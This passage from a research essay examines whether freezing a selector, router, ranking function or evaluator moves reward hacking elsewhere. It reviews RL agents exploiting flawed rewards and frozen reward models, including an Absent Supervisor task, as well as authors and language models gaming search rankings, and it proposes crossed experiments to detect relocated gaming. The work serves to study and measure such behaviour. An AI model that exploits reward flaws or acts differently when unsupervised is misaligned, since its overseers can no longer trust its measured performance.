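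The rule is less dependable when the critics have little to learn from. In another maze test, actors built on demonstrations for other goals led the agent towards the wrong places until their critics learned how little reward those actors earned. When all the demonstrations were for other goals, the system did slightly worse than an agent without demonstrations. Rietz and colleagues used a reward that gives feedback throughout the maze in this test, because the original reward is close to zero except near the goal. They concede that with many misleading actors and a reward only for success, the rule might never distinguish good actors from bad ones.

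Another result in the same paper is a reason to be cautious about the broader assumption behind the objection, that training will find a way round a frozen part whenever one exists. PARROT, an earlier method, has a single actor that steers one frozen model of demonstrated actions, rather than a frozen selector. Because the model is invertible, the actor could in theory learn commands that cancel the model's influence and produce any behaviour. When the demonstrations were for the wrong goal, training did not find such commands, and PARROT never solved the maze in 1.5 million steps. The system with an additional unrestricted actor solved it every time after about 500,000 steps.

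### A frozen evaluator

A designer worried about the critics might freeze them too, but then nothing would correct an overestimate. A baseline in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) gives some idea of the consequences. The baseline freezes an evaluator, which scores actions, rather than a selector, which chooses between components. It is therefore evidence about the scores that the formula uses, and only indirectly about frozen selectors.

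Opryshko and colleagues built or adapted seven tasks whose rewards have known flaws. In one, a simulated ant earns reward for walking forwards, but hard impacts at high speed trigger a sensor fault that adds a large false bonus. They trained a reward model, a network that predicts the reward for each action, on data collected before the agent found the flaw. The baseline freezes this model and trains the agent on its predictions instead of the observed reward. For comparison, an "oracle" agent trains on the true reward. They ran each task with ten random seeds.

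Agents trained on the observed reward learned to exploit the flaws. The baseline matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks, so freezing the evaluator usually prevented most of the damage. The ant task was one of the five, but the agent still found errors in the frozen model. Its observed reward, which includes the false bonus, was about 2.7 times that of the method the paper proposes. In one seed, the model's predicted reward rose far above anything the ant could truly achieve, and true performance collapsed. This happened in only one of ten seeds, so the effect on the average was small and not statistically significant.

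The baseline failed much more consistently in a task called Absent Supervisor. The shortest route to the goal crosses a forbidden cell, and the observed reward penalises this only when a supervisor is present. The designers want the agent to avoid the cell in either case. The supervisor was always present during the initial training, but only half the time afterwards. In nine of ten seeds, the agent with the frozen model did worse than the worst oracle agent. Its observed reward was also low, so it wasn't benefiting from the lack of a penalty when the supervisor was absent. It was apparently exploiting the frozen model's errors in situations the model had not been trained on, so freezing the model had replaced the flawed observed reward with another flawed proxy.

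In the remaining task, where a robot waters tomatoes, the agent's observed reward also rose while its true performance fell. Comparing the baseline with the paper's own method is unfair in this task, because that method had access to an accurate model of the world and the baseline could not use one.

That method lets the reward model keep learning but controls what it learns from. When an observed reward differs from the prediction, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies with the current reward model and value estimates, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower. The method performed about as well as the oracle in all seven tasks, including Absent Supervisor, but training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long in the three tasks with simulated robots. The copies have to train for a while before they are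 compared. Checking after every update did not work reliably, because by the time the agent's behaviour changed, the evaluator had already learned to score it highly.

The critics in Rietz and colleagues' system also keep learning, which protects them from the errors of a frozen evaluator. But they learn from the observed reward without any such check. If that reward contained a false bonus, an actor that found it would get a higher estimate, and the fixed formula would select that actor more often.

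## Documents and memories written for a fixed ranking function

Hash-routed experts cannot change which tokens they receive, and the actors in Rietz and colleagues' system earned no reward for being selected. In search, by contrast, authors usually want the engine to select their documents and can keep rewriting them until it does.

A retrieval system takes a query, scores every document and returns the highest-scoring few. Older scoring functions mostly count how often the query's words occur in the document. Newer ones turn the query and the document into vectors and measure how closely the vectors align. Researchers call it "competitive search" when authors see the ranking and revise their documents to rank higher.

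Suppose a fixed function scores documents by the number of query-term matches per 100 words. For the query "roof repair", document A has 100 words and three matches, so it scores 3. Document B is more informative and scores 5. If A's author replaces three other words with "roof" or "repair", A scores 6 and moves above B without telling the reader anything new. The author could also reach 6 by cutting 50 words of padding, which leaves three matches in 50 words. Readers would probably prefer that version. The function scores both revisions identically, so a better rank does not show that a document has improved, and somebody has to judge relevance and quality separately.

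### Copying the top-ranked document

Web authors can usually see a ranking but not the function that produced it, so the top documents are their best clue to what scores well. Raifer and colleagues found that authors in a student competition tended to copy documents that had ranked highly. Goren and Tennenholtz (2021) later tested what this copying could lead to in *Driving the Herd*.

One hundred students from a course on information retrieval took part in 240 competitions, each with one query and five rounds. In each competition, two students' documents were ranked together with documents from the earlier competition. The students began with a relevant example and wrote up to 150 words. After each round they saw all the submissions in ranked order and could revise their own, and higher ranks earned bonus points towards their grade. Five annotators judged the relevance of every student document,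 so relevance was measured separately from rank.

In many of the competitions, the researchers put a document of their own in first place regardless of its score. For the query "barbados", where the task was to find information on the island's history, one planted document was about two pirates.

| Document planted in first place | What happened to the students' documents |
|---|---|
| Relevant but very short (30 words on average) | They became much shorter |
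| Relevant, with no query terms | They used fewer query terms, then more again in the last rounds |
| Not relevant, with query terms | Annotators judged them relevant much less often |
| None (control) | They used more query terms, with no clear fall in relevance |

The students knew that search engines reward query terms, but they removed these terms from their documents because the top document had none. Economists call this herding, where people follow others and disregard their own knowledge. The students later put the terms back, probably because removing them had lowered their documents' rank.

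The fall in relevance is the most dramatic of these results, but Goren and Tennenholtz produced it by overriding the ranking function. In the control, which is closer to an ordinary frozen selector, the students adapted to the function by using more query terms, but their documents stayed about as relevant as before. The function itself may have helped keep them relevant, because one of its inputs was a human rating of whether each document was valid, stuffed with keywords or spam. Without these ratings, the students would have had more to gain from keyword stuffing.

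Another 60 competitions used a ranking function that favoured one sub-topic, such as the Barbados flag, but had no planted document for students to copy. The wording of the students' documents still moved towards the favoured sub-topic. The documents' relevance to the wider topic fluctuated but ended almost where it began. An error in a fixed function can therefore spread into the documents without making any one of them irrelevant, but the collection as a whole covers less of the topic when every author writes about the flag.

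### Ranking for several queries at once

An author who wants a document to rank well for several queries has less freedom to edit it, because an edit that helps with one query may hurt with another. Nachimovsky and Raiber (2024), in *Competitive Retrieval*, gave 84 students three phrasings of the same information need and ran ten rounds on each of 30 topics. They compared two fixed ranking functions. One combined nine features, including query-term counts, document length and a neural similarity score, and the other used the neural score alone.

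Under the feature-based function, about two-thirds of the documents that ranked first for any of the three queries ranked first for all of them, compared with only 7–9% under the neural function. This may be partly because four of the nine features describe only the document, such as its length and its share of common words like "the", so a high score on them helps the document for every query. Documents did tend to grow longer and cover more of the common words as they rose to first place, especially under the feature-based function, although the students didn't know what it measured.

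Annotators again judged the documents separately from their ranks and found over 97% of the students' documents relevant. Quality ratings were similar under both functions. At least three of five annotators marked 9% of the documents as keyword-stuffed when students worked without AI tools, and 6% when they could use them. The neural function was harder to satisfy across queries, but it did not lead to noticeably better or worse documents. It also has a drawback for users, since two people who phrase the same question differently are more likely to get different top results.

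Some of the proxy optimisation in this study came from the students' bonus rule, and no choice of ranking function, frozen or trainable, would have removed that incentive. The bonus depended on the median of a student's three ranks, so a document that came first, first and last earned as much as one that came first three times. One student noticed this and told an AI tool to concentrate on two of the queries.

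### Language models as authors

In *CSP*, Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) replaced the students with language models. In each competition, four or five copies of one model competed for 30 rounds on each of 30 queries. Each copy had its own persona, such as an English teacher or a professional editor. The prompt included earlier rankings and instructed the copy to improve its rank while staying close to its original document.

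The simulated authors copied as well. The winning documents grew more alike from round to round, and the documents as a whole were less varied than in a comparable competition between students. With Gemma 2 as the author, only about half of the five documents were still distinct by the end. The choice of model affected the course of a competition more than the choice among three ranking functions did. The set-up may partly explain the loss of variety, because copies of one model are likely to write alike even without a ranking to copy from. Nachimovsky and Raiber found that students who could use AI tools wrote more varied documents than those who could not.

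Mordo and colleagues had three annotators judge the top-ranked document in every second round. On a scale from 0 to 3, quality was between 2.3 and 2.7 for the simulated authors and about 2.1 for the students, whose documents were slightly more relevant. In the longer competitions with five authors, quality fell very slightly over the 30 rounds. When the prompt told the models not to copy, quality and relevance were lower in most rounds, so copying apparently passed on good features along with whatever else had raised a document's rank.

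These judgements cover only winning documents, and the instruction to stay close to the original would have limited any drift. Models also never revised their documents without a ranking, so the slight fall in quality may have come from repeated rewriting alone.

In all three studies, authors adapted to a fixed ranking function. The researchers measured little harm to individual documents unless they planted a bad example, and the clearest harm was a loss of variety. None compared a fixed function with one that the operator retrained between rounds, so the studies can't show whether freezing the function made authors adapt more.

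### When the revisions stop

Game theory can be used to work out whether authors will ever finish revising. In an equilibrium, no author can gain by changing their document while the others leave theirs alone. An equilibrium is easy to find when there is only one query, the ranking function favours a single ideal amount of emphasis on that query, and the authors know the function, because every author can write the ideal document. If the authors don't know the function, copying past winners can also be an equilibrium, according to a proof by Raifer and colleagues.

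Several queries make this harder, because a document has limited space. In Nachimovsky and Raiber's model, each document divides its emphasis among m queries, with shares that add up to at most 1. Its score for a query is highest when that query's share is exactly p, and falls off on either side. Each of n authors wants to come first for as many queries as possible. An equilibrium in which no author randomises exists exactly when

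p ≤ 1 / max(⌈2m/n − 1⌉, 1)

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. For two authors and three queries, the limit is 1/2. If p is 0.5, both authors can write a document with shares of (0.5, 0.5, 0), and neither can win the third query without losing one of the others. If p is 0.6, no document can be ideal for two queries, and at least one author always has a profitable revision. When there are at least as many authors as queries, an equilibrium always exists because the authors can specialise.

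Even if an equilibrium exists, authors who keep making their best available revision may never reach it. Nachimovsky and Raiber give an example with p = 0.5.

| Step | Author A's shares | Author B's shares | Queries won by A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3, 0.4, 0 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 2 and 1 |
| B revises | 0.3, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0 and 3 |
| A revises | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 2 and 1 |
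| B revises | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0, 0.4, 0.3 | 1 and 2 |

The last row is the first row with the authors swapped and the first and third queries exchanged, so the same moves can repeat forever even though the ranking function never changes.

An operator might try to prevent copying by ranking for variety. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses two existing ways to do this, both of which fill the ranking from the top down. A coverage method favours documents about aspects of the query that higher-ranked documents have not covered, and a novelty method favours documents that differ from those above them. The analysis is purely theoretical and assumes that document authors know the ranking function and that an author's reward equals the benefit readers get from the document at its rank.

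Under the coverage method, all the authors may still write the same document. Suppose a query has two equally likely aspects, at positions 0 and 1 on a line, and a document's match with an aspect is 1 minus the squared distance between them. A document halfway between matches both aspects at 0.75, while a document entirely about one of them matches at 1 and 0, an average of 0.5. The halfway document is therefore best for first place. It covers both aspects equally, so they still need equal coverage afterwards, and the halfway document is also best for second place and every place after that. Reinman and colleagues prove this for all symmetric distributions of aspects. With asymmetric distributions, there may be no equilibrium.

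The novelty method prevents copying because a copy ranked below its original earns nothing. With two authors, there is always an equilibrium in which they publish different documents. With three, there may be no equilibrium, and the authors may keep revising their documents.

Reinman and colleagues address this by computing the ranking score from the same measure of reader benefit that determines the authors' rewards. The first author then writes the best possible document, the second writes the best one given the first, and so on. No author gains by deviating, so an equilibrium is guaranteed, though the documents in it are not always varied. The method also needs an accurate measure of what benefits readers, and if the operator had one, authors would have little left to exploit in the ranking.

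### Notes that an agent keeps for itself

Some language-model agents keep notes on past tasks and retrieve them for new ones. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Only When Needed*, describe one such agent, ProactAgent. Each of its notes has a content field and a when-to-use field. A frozen, off-the-shelf encoder compares the agent's query with the when-to-use field alone, so that field largely determines whether the agent sees the note, though the note's usefulness depends on its content. If the when-to-use field came to match more queries, the system would retrieve the note more often even though its content was no more useful.

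A separate model writes ProactAgent's notes, and training updates only the agent, so no reward teaches the writer to make its descriptions match more queries. Drift can still happen through selection among the notes. The score of note r for query q is

score = similarity(q, r) + λp

where p counts the successful runs in which the agent retrieved the note, and λ sets how much that count matters. The count never goes down, and the system never deletes a note.

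Suppose, for example, that λ is 0.01 and two notes compete for one place. A narrow note about heating food has a similarity of 0.8 with queries about heating and almost none with others. A vague note "for any household task" has a similarity of 0.6 with every query. In each round, the agent succeeds at six kinds of task, one of which is heating. The narrow note's score rises by 0.01 per round and the vague note's by 0.05, so after five rounds both score 0.85 on heating. From then on, the vague note ranks first for heating too. If the agent then starts to fail at heating, the vague note still ranks first, because failures do not lower the count.

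Cai and colleagues' ProactAgent already collects data that could prevent this. To teach the agent when retrieval is worthwhile, the system replays some runs up to a point where the agent retrieved notes, then continues without them and compares the outcomes. If the system scored notes by that difference instead of by success, the vague note would gain nothing from tasks the agent would have completed anyway.

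In MemHarness, which Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *MemHarness*, trained on household tasks and online shopping, the agent does write its own notes. Its retriever is also a fixed encoder. The reward covers how the agent retrieves, interprets and acts on notes, but not how it writes them. The same weights do all of this, so training could still change the writing as a side effect. To remove bad notes, the system gives each one a usefulness score:

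usefulness = (successes + 1) / (uses + 2)

A note can be deleted if it has been used at least three times and its score is below 0.3. A note with no successes in three uses scores 0.2, so it can be deleted, but a single success would have raised its score to 0.4, above the threshold.

This rule removes notes that often accompany failure, however broadly they match. But a note's score also depends heavily on how good the agent is. The trained agent succeeded in 85.2% of household tasks, so a note with no effect would score about 0.85 and stay. Before reinforcement learning, the model succeeded in only 7.6%. At that rate, there would be a 79% chance that the agent failed three times in a row with the same note and the note was deleted. A fairer rule would compare the agent's success with and without the note on similar tasks.

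Duplicates can also let one idea crowd out others. MemHarness filters out notes with similar meanings at retrieval, whereas ProactAgent rejects a new note only if its when-to-use field matches an existing note's word for word, so a note with one word changed in that field would count as new.

### Tool descriptions

An agent that chooses among external tools usually reads a short description of each one. A company that earns money from calls to its tool has an incentive to get it chosen more often, just as the owner of a web page has an incentive to rank higher, and it can edit the description without changing the tool. This makes proxy optimisation unusually easy to measure, because if only the description changes, a rise in calls cannot come from a better tool. Some edits would still be useful, since a clearer description can help an agent pick the right tool for a task. A tester could distinguish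 these from harmful edits by checking whether the agent completes more tasks after the edit or merely calls the edited tool more often.

### Readers trained on one retriever's results

The model that reads the retrieved text can also adapt to a frozen retriever. Suppose a retriever returns three documents and puts the right one first for 90% of training questions. A reader that always answers from the first document will be right 90% of the time, and has little to gain from learning to compare all three. With another retriever that found the right document just as often but put it first only half the time, the same reader would be right only half the time.

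A reader can co-adapt to the retriever it trains with, which does no harm until somebody replaces the retriever. One could detect this by training a reader with each of two retrievers, then testing both readers with both retrievers. If each reader does best with the retriever it trained with, the readers have co-adapted. In ProactAgent, the wording of queries could co-adapt too, since training rewards queries that retrieve useful notes through one particular encoder.

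Wu and colleagues report a related test that keeps the retriever but changes what the agent does with the notes it retrieves. Before acting, MemHarness normally rewrites each note to fit the current situation or rejects it. The table shows the same trained agent's success rates when it acts on different text.

| What the agent acts on | Household tasks | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Notes it has rewritten itself | 85.2% | 75.6% |
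| Notes rewritten by a general-purpose model | 77.7% | 71.8% |
| Notes as retrieved | 79.6% | 74.6% |
| No notes | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The agent did worse with notes rewritten by another model than with no notes at all. It may have become used to its own way of writing notes, though the general-purpose model, which had no training on these tasks, may also have given poorer advice. Removing the notes altogether lowered the agent's score by only about two points, so it had not come to depend heavily on its retriever. The household figures may be unreliable, because the scores without notes are identical in every category to those from a separate test with unfamiliar room layouts, and one set is probably a copy.

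The MemHarness reward also contains a small proxy. Success earns 10 points, and following the required format earns up to 0.1, including 0.033 for retrieving notes between one and five times per task. MemHarness trains with GRPO, which scales rewards by their spread within each group, so when all attempts at a task have the same outcome, the format bonus is the only thing left to optimise. For example, if all eight attempts succeed and differ only in that four retrieve notes and four do not, the first four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as if the first four had succeeded and the others had failed.

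On the shopping tasks, the trained agent still retrieved notes often but rejected 56% of them. It may have been retrieving partly for the bonus, or the notes it accepted may have been worth the effort. Any retrieval for the bonus would be leftover proxy optimisation, because the bonus would reward it the same way if the retriever were trainable.

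## How to tell relocated proxy optimisation from ordinary specialisation

If we call MemHarness's extra retrievals leftover proxy optimisation, we are predicting the result of a run in which the retriever also trains, and nobody has reported such a run. Most judgements about relocation in the earlier cases have the same weakness, because researchers seldom train a system both with its selector free and with it frozen, and measure the outcome they actually want. To decide the question, researchers would have to train one system in all four combinations of free or frozen selector and free or frozen components.

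### The crossed experiment

Each of the four conditions needs two measurements, the surrogate and an external measure. The external measure must play no part in training or in choosing which checkpoint to keep, or it becomes a surrogate too. Suppose a coding model earns reward for passing tests it can see, and the experimenter also runs equally difficult hidden tests. Good code passes both, so the gap between the two pass rates is a simple measure of proxy optimisation. The numbers below are invented.

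| What training can change | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Selector only | 50% | 42% | 8 |
| Components only | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Selector and components | 80% | 62% | 18 |

The components widen the gap by 10 points whether the selector is frozen (from 0 to 10) or free (from 8 to 18). Their proxy optimisation is therefore left over, and freezing has removed the selector's 8 points. The q-and-b example had the same pattern, except that true value fell. Here the hidden pass rate rises in every run because most of the training is useful, so an experimenter who checked only for a fall would miss the gaming.

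Relocation appears when the components add more to the gap with the selector frozen than with it free:

relocated = (G_C − G₀) − (G_SC − G_S)

G is the gap, and the subscripts show whether the components (C), the selector (S), both or neither could train. If the components-only run had ended with a gap of 16, the formula would give 16 − 10 = 6 points of relocation. The freeze would still have been worthwhile, because it removed 8 points and relocated 6. With a gap of 22, it would have relocated 12 points and left the system worse off than with a free selector. A negative result means freezing also reduced the components' share.

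These figures come from the end of training, when the frozen system passed 70% of the visible tests and the free one 80%. Some of the difference in their gaps may arise because the frozen system was optimised less. The experimenter should therefore save checkpoints and check the free system's gap when it first reached 70%. If that gap was also 10 points, the same as the frozen system's, freezing achieved no more than stopping early would have. A gap of 15 would mean the frozen system reached the same score with less gaming, and a gap of 4 would mean it did so with more. Developers who train to a target score particularly need this comparison, but it isn't always possible. When Morrison and colleagues froze the shared layers, the reward hardly rose, so the frozen run never reached a score at which a comparison would be useful.

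To identify ordinary specialisation, the experimenter could repeat the runs with a reward based on a broad set of hidden tests, keeping a separate set for measurement. The components would still adapt to the frozen selector, but tricks that work only on the visible tests would no longer raise the reward. Changes that occur under both rewards are probably specialisation, while those that occur only under the flawed reward may be relocated proxy optimisation.

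### Studies that cover part of the design

Published experiments usually cover one or two of the four conditions. *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* trained only OLMoE's routers on contaminated data, which was enough to produce an unwanted behaviour while accuracy on clean inputs held. *ExPLoRe* (2026) covers the opposite condition in image models. It freezes the routing during fine-tuning and lets the experts adapt, because fine-tuning otherwise "overwrites routing patterns with task-specific shortcuts". The experts could learn the shortcuts instead. Comparing models fine-tuned with and without frozen routing on images where the shortcuts give wrong answers would show whether they do.

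*Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Suzuki and Okumura, 2026) comes closest to the full design. In multi-agent pathfinding, many agents move on a grid, and each has to reach its own goal without collisions. Suzuki and Okumura train one expert for each of four kinds of map, such as mazes and warehouses, then freeze the experts and train a router that blends their outputs. An optional last stage trains the router and experts together by reinforcement learning. The full design would also need a run that freezes the trained router and continues training only the experts.

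Reward and quality already differ in their set-up. Among successful attempts, the reward is higher the sooner the last agent arrives, but they judge a solution by the total travel time of all the agents, where less is better. If two agents arrive after 6 and 10 steps, the total is 16 and the attempt ends at step 10. If both arrive after 9 steps, the total is 18 but the attempt ends at step 9, so the worse solution gets the higher reward. Adding the missing run and recording both reward and total travel time would make this a small crossed experiment.

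Synthetic data would make the result easier to interpret. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) generated data from known rules. In the simplest version, each input is a pair of numbers with a label that specifies how to weight them in a sum. They compared modules whose selector always followed the label with modules whose selector was learned. The fixed selector did better, and specialisation helped a lot when there were many rules but little when there were few. The loss rewarded correct answers, so the modules had no flawed proxy to exploit. But an experimenter could add a known error to the training answers for one rule, then check which modules learn the error under each selector and how strongly.

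### Swapping or randomising the selector

Cheaper tests take a finished system and change its selector without any further training. If performance drops, the components depended on the selector's choices.

In *Terrain Traversal Without Motion Priors*, Ly, Le and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated humanoid robot with five experts, each for one kind of terrain, such as stairs going up or hurdles. During training, the true terrain label decides which expert runs, so the experts learn under fixed assignments. After training, a separate classifier, called the gate, recognises the terrain from a map of the ground and chooses the expert. Ly and colleagues also trained a gate without labels, which had to learn a useful division from the reward. They then re-ran both finished systems under different routing and measured the change in total reward, called the return.

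| Routing after training | Four systems with labelled gates | System with a label-free gate |
|---|---|---|
| Gate's top choice only | +1.8 to +7% | −101% |
| Random expert at every step | −55 to −61% | −121% |
| Equal mix of all five experts | −34 to −41% | −5% |

From the first column, Ly and colleagues infer that a labelled gate picks an expert suited to the situation, since using its top choice is harmless and using a random expert greatly lowers the return. In the second column, using any single expert ruins the policy (a fall of more than 100% means the return became negative), whereas an equal mix barely lowers the return. They conclude that these experts work as an ensemble, in which only the average of all five outputs is useful. Two variants of the label-free gate gave the same pattern.

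The random-routing figures probably overstate the value of choosing well. The robot acts 50 times a second, so drawing a new expert at every step changes the expert about 40 times a second, and none of the experts was trained under such switching. Ly and colleagues point out that keeping one random expert for a whole episode would separate the effect of a wrong choice from that of constant switching, but they did not run that control.

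Strong dependence on the selector doesn't prove that the division of labour was needed either. On the training terrain, a single network without experts progressed at least as far as three of the four systems with labelled gates. Each training episode contained only one kind of terrain, so a policy never had to switch partway through an episode, and Ly and colleagues suggest that this left routing little to contribute.

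They measured these changes in reward, which is the main limitation for the objection. Random routing would cause a large drop in reward whether an expert climbs stairs properly or exploits a fault in the reward on stairs. Recording an external measure as well would help to distinguish the two cases. In the coding example, if one expert had learned to recognise the visible tests, sending its inputs to other experts should reduce the visible pass rate much more than the hidden pass rate. If it had become good at its share of the problems, both should fall.

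A single swap also can't show whether freezing increased the dependence. Qiu and colleagues tested this by randomising the routing of models fine-tuned with frozen and trainable routers, and found practically the same drop in both. The MiMo developers restored an old router for a different purpose, to find out how much of the learning was in the router. To look for relocation, one could test the experts from a frozen run and a free run under one run's router, and compare the gaps between the surrogate and external measures. One set of experts will be less adapted to that router, so the test should be repeated with the other run's router. A larger gap for the frozen run's experts under both routers would be good evidence of relocation.

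Random routing throughout training, as in *Self-Routing*, can't show how much a finished expert relies on its router, because experts trained this way never had a consistent router to rely on.

### Specialisation scores

A specialisation score measures how closely the components' strengths match known categories of input. Davtyan, Acuaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts*, trained four copies of a network to fill in the hidden parts of images from six sources, including faces, flowers and aerial photographs. They call the network with the lowest loss on an image its expert, e, and define

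specialisation = MI(e, y) / min(H(e), H(y))

where y is the image's source, MI is mutual information (how much knowing one tells you about the other) and H is entropy. With two networks and two equally common sources, the score is 1 if one network is always best on faces and the other on flowers, and 0 if each is best on half of both. A score near 1 is also possible when one network is best on almost everything and the others own tiny niches, so they report separately how evenly the expert role is spread.

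Training loss is a poor guide to quality here because an image can be plausibly completed in many ways. Davtyan and colleagues therefore judged quality by how often the five patches in the image that best matched a predicted patch included the one at its true position.

| How images were assigned in training | Specialisation | Quality, best network on each image | Quality, worst network on each image |
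|---|---|---|---|
| One network, all images | – | 0.653 | 0.653 |
| Fixed random split | 0.011 | 0.650 | 0.634 |
| Fixed split by similarity (k-means) | 0.957 | 0.678 | 0.535 |
| Learned router | 0.788 | 0.678 | 0.533 |

Both splits in the middle rows are fixed selectors, yet one produced almost no specialisation and the other almost complete specialisation. How far components specialise therefore depends on how the selector divides the inputs, not just on whether it is frozen. The specialisation score also doesn't determine quality, since the learned router matched the k-means split's quality with much less specialisation. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) likewise found that a loss rewarding a clear match between tasks and experts produced such a match but left accuracy about the same.

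The last column shows that the specialised networks became much worse at images outside their own share. An auditor who tested every component on all the images could mistake this for damage, but a reliable selector would rarely send the networks those images. Auditors should test components mainly on the inputs they receive, unless somebody plans to reuse them elsewhere.

Many specialisation scores for language models measure only where the router sends tokens. In a 35-billion-parameter model, *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compared the 64 busiest experts per layer for Wikipedia text with the 64 busiest for code. The two sets overlapped by 16.4%, compared with 25% expected by chance. This is a clear division of traffic, but a frozen random router could also separate prose from code if their hidden states differed enough, whatever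 its experts had learned. Ly and colleagues make a similar point about their labelled gate, which sends each terrain almost entirely to one expert. A good terrain classifier has to do that, even if all five experts have learned the same behaviour.

Evenly spread traffic is a still weaker sign. In *Routing in Gradient Space*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) measured purity, the share of each expert's gradient that came from its main task. Among seven methods compared on text classification, the one with the most even load had lower purity than ordinary training and was 1.6 points less accurate. Higher purity also doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. In another setting, one method had higher purity than their own but was 1.8 points less accurate. Li, Du and colleagues treat the match between tasks and experts only as a diagnostic, because different tasks may usefully share an expert.

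Their idea could be adapted to look for gaming. An experimenter would mark the training examples on which the surrogate is known to give undeserved credit, then measure what share of each expert's gradient comes from them. An increase in that share when the selector is frozen would suggest relocation. An ordinary specialisation score would not reveal this, because it would be the same for an expert that specialises in writing Python and one that specialises in fooling Python tests.

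### Comparing the chosen route with others

In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a router chooses good experts. They took correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written to difficult mathematics problems. For each token, they kept the model fixed and tried 32 other sets of eight experts in place of the eight chosen in the last layer, sampling them from the router's 32 highest-scoring experts. Every set uses the same amount of computation. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the solution's next token under each set.

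For the 79% of tokens that were easy under almost any route, the choice of route hardly mattered. For the hardest 7%, the usual route gave the correct token an average probability of 40.2%, and the best route tried gave it 60.6%. The usual route was the best of the 33 for only 0.8% of these tokens, compared with the 3% expected by chance. It still looks about average, because it came in the top ten 36.7% of the time, slightly more than the 30% expected by chance. The 20-point gap also overstates the alternatives' advantage, since the best of 32 attempts, picked using the correct answer, will usually beat a single choice. Yoon and colleagues add that a token in a correct solution may have been a lucky guess, which would exaggerate the room for improvement.

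To check that a router could use some of this room for improvement, they trained only the last layer's router to prefer the better routes, with every expert frozen. The chance of solving a competition problem rose slightly for most of the attempt limits they tested. This is the selector-only condition of the crossed experiment, but here the result was useful rather than harmful.

The test can also help to predict relocation. In the squared-error model of Xu, Deng and Zeng, freezing the router moved optimisation into the experts only if the router could have met the target by selection alone. Comparing routes gives a rough estimate of how much selection could achieve. In Yoon and colleagues' main experiment, switching to the best route tried in the last layer would raise the probability of the correct token by about three percentage points, averaged over all tokens. An ordinary router would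 probably gain less, because the prediction loss is computed only for the route that ran. If a similar test on a flawed reward showed almost no gain from rerouting, freezing the selector would relocate little optimisation.

However, "best" here means best at predicting the next token, which training already rewards. If this proxy is flawed, the route that scores best on it may lead to the component that exploits it most effectively, and the designers would want the router to avoid that route. Scoring each route on the external measure as well would reveal such cases. Even then, the comparison only describes the components as they are now, not what they would learn if training continued with the selector frozen.
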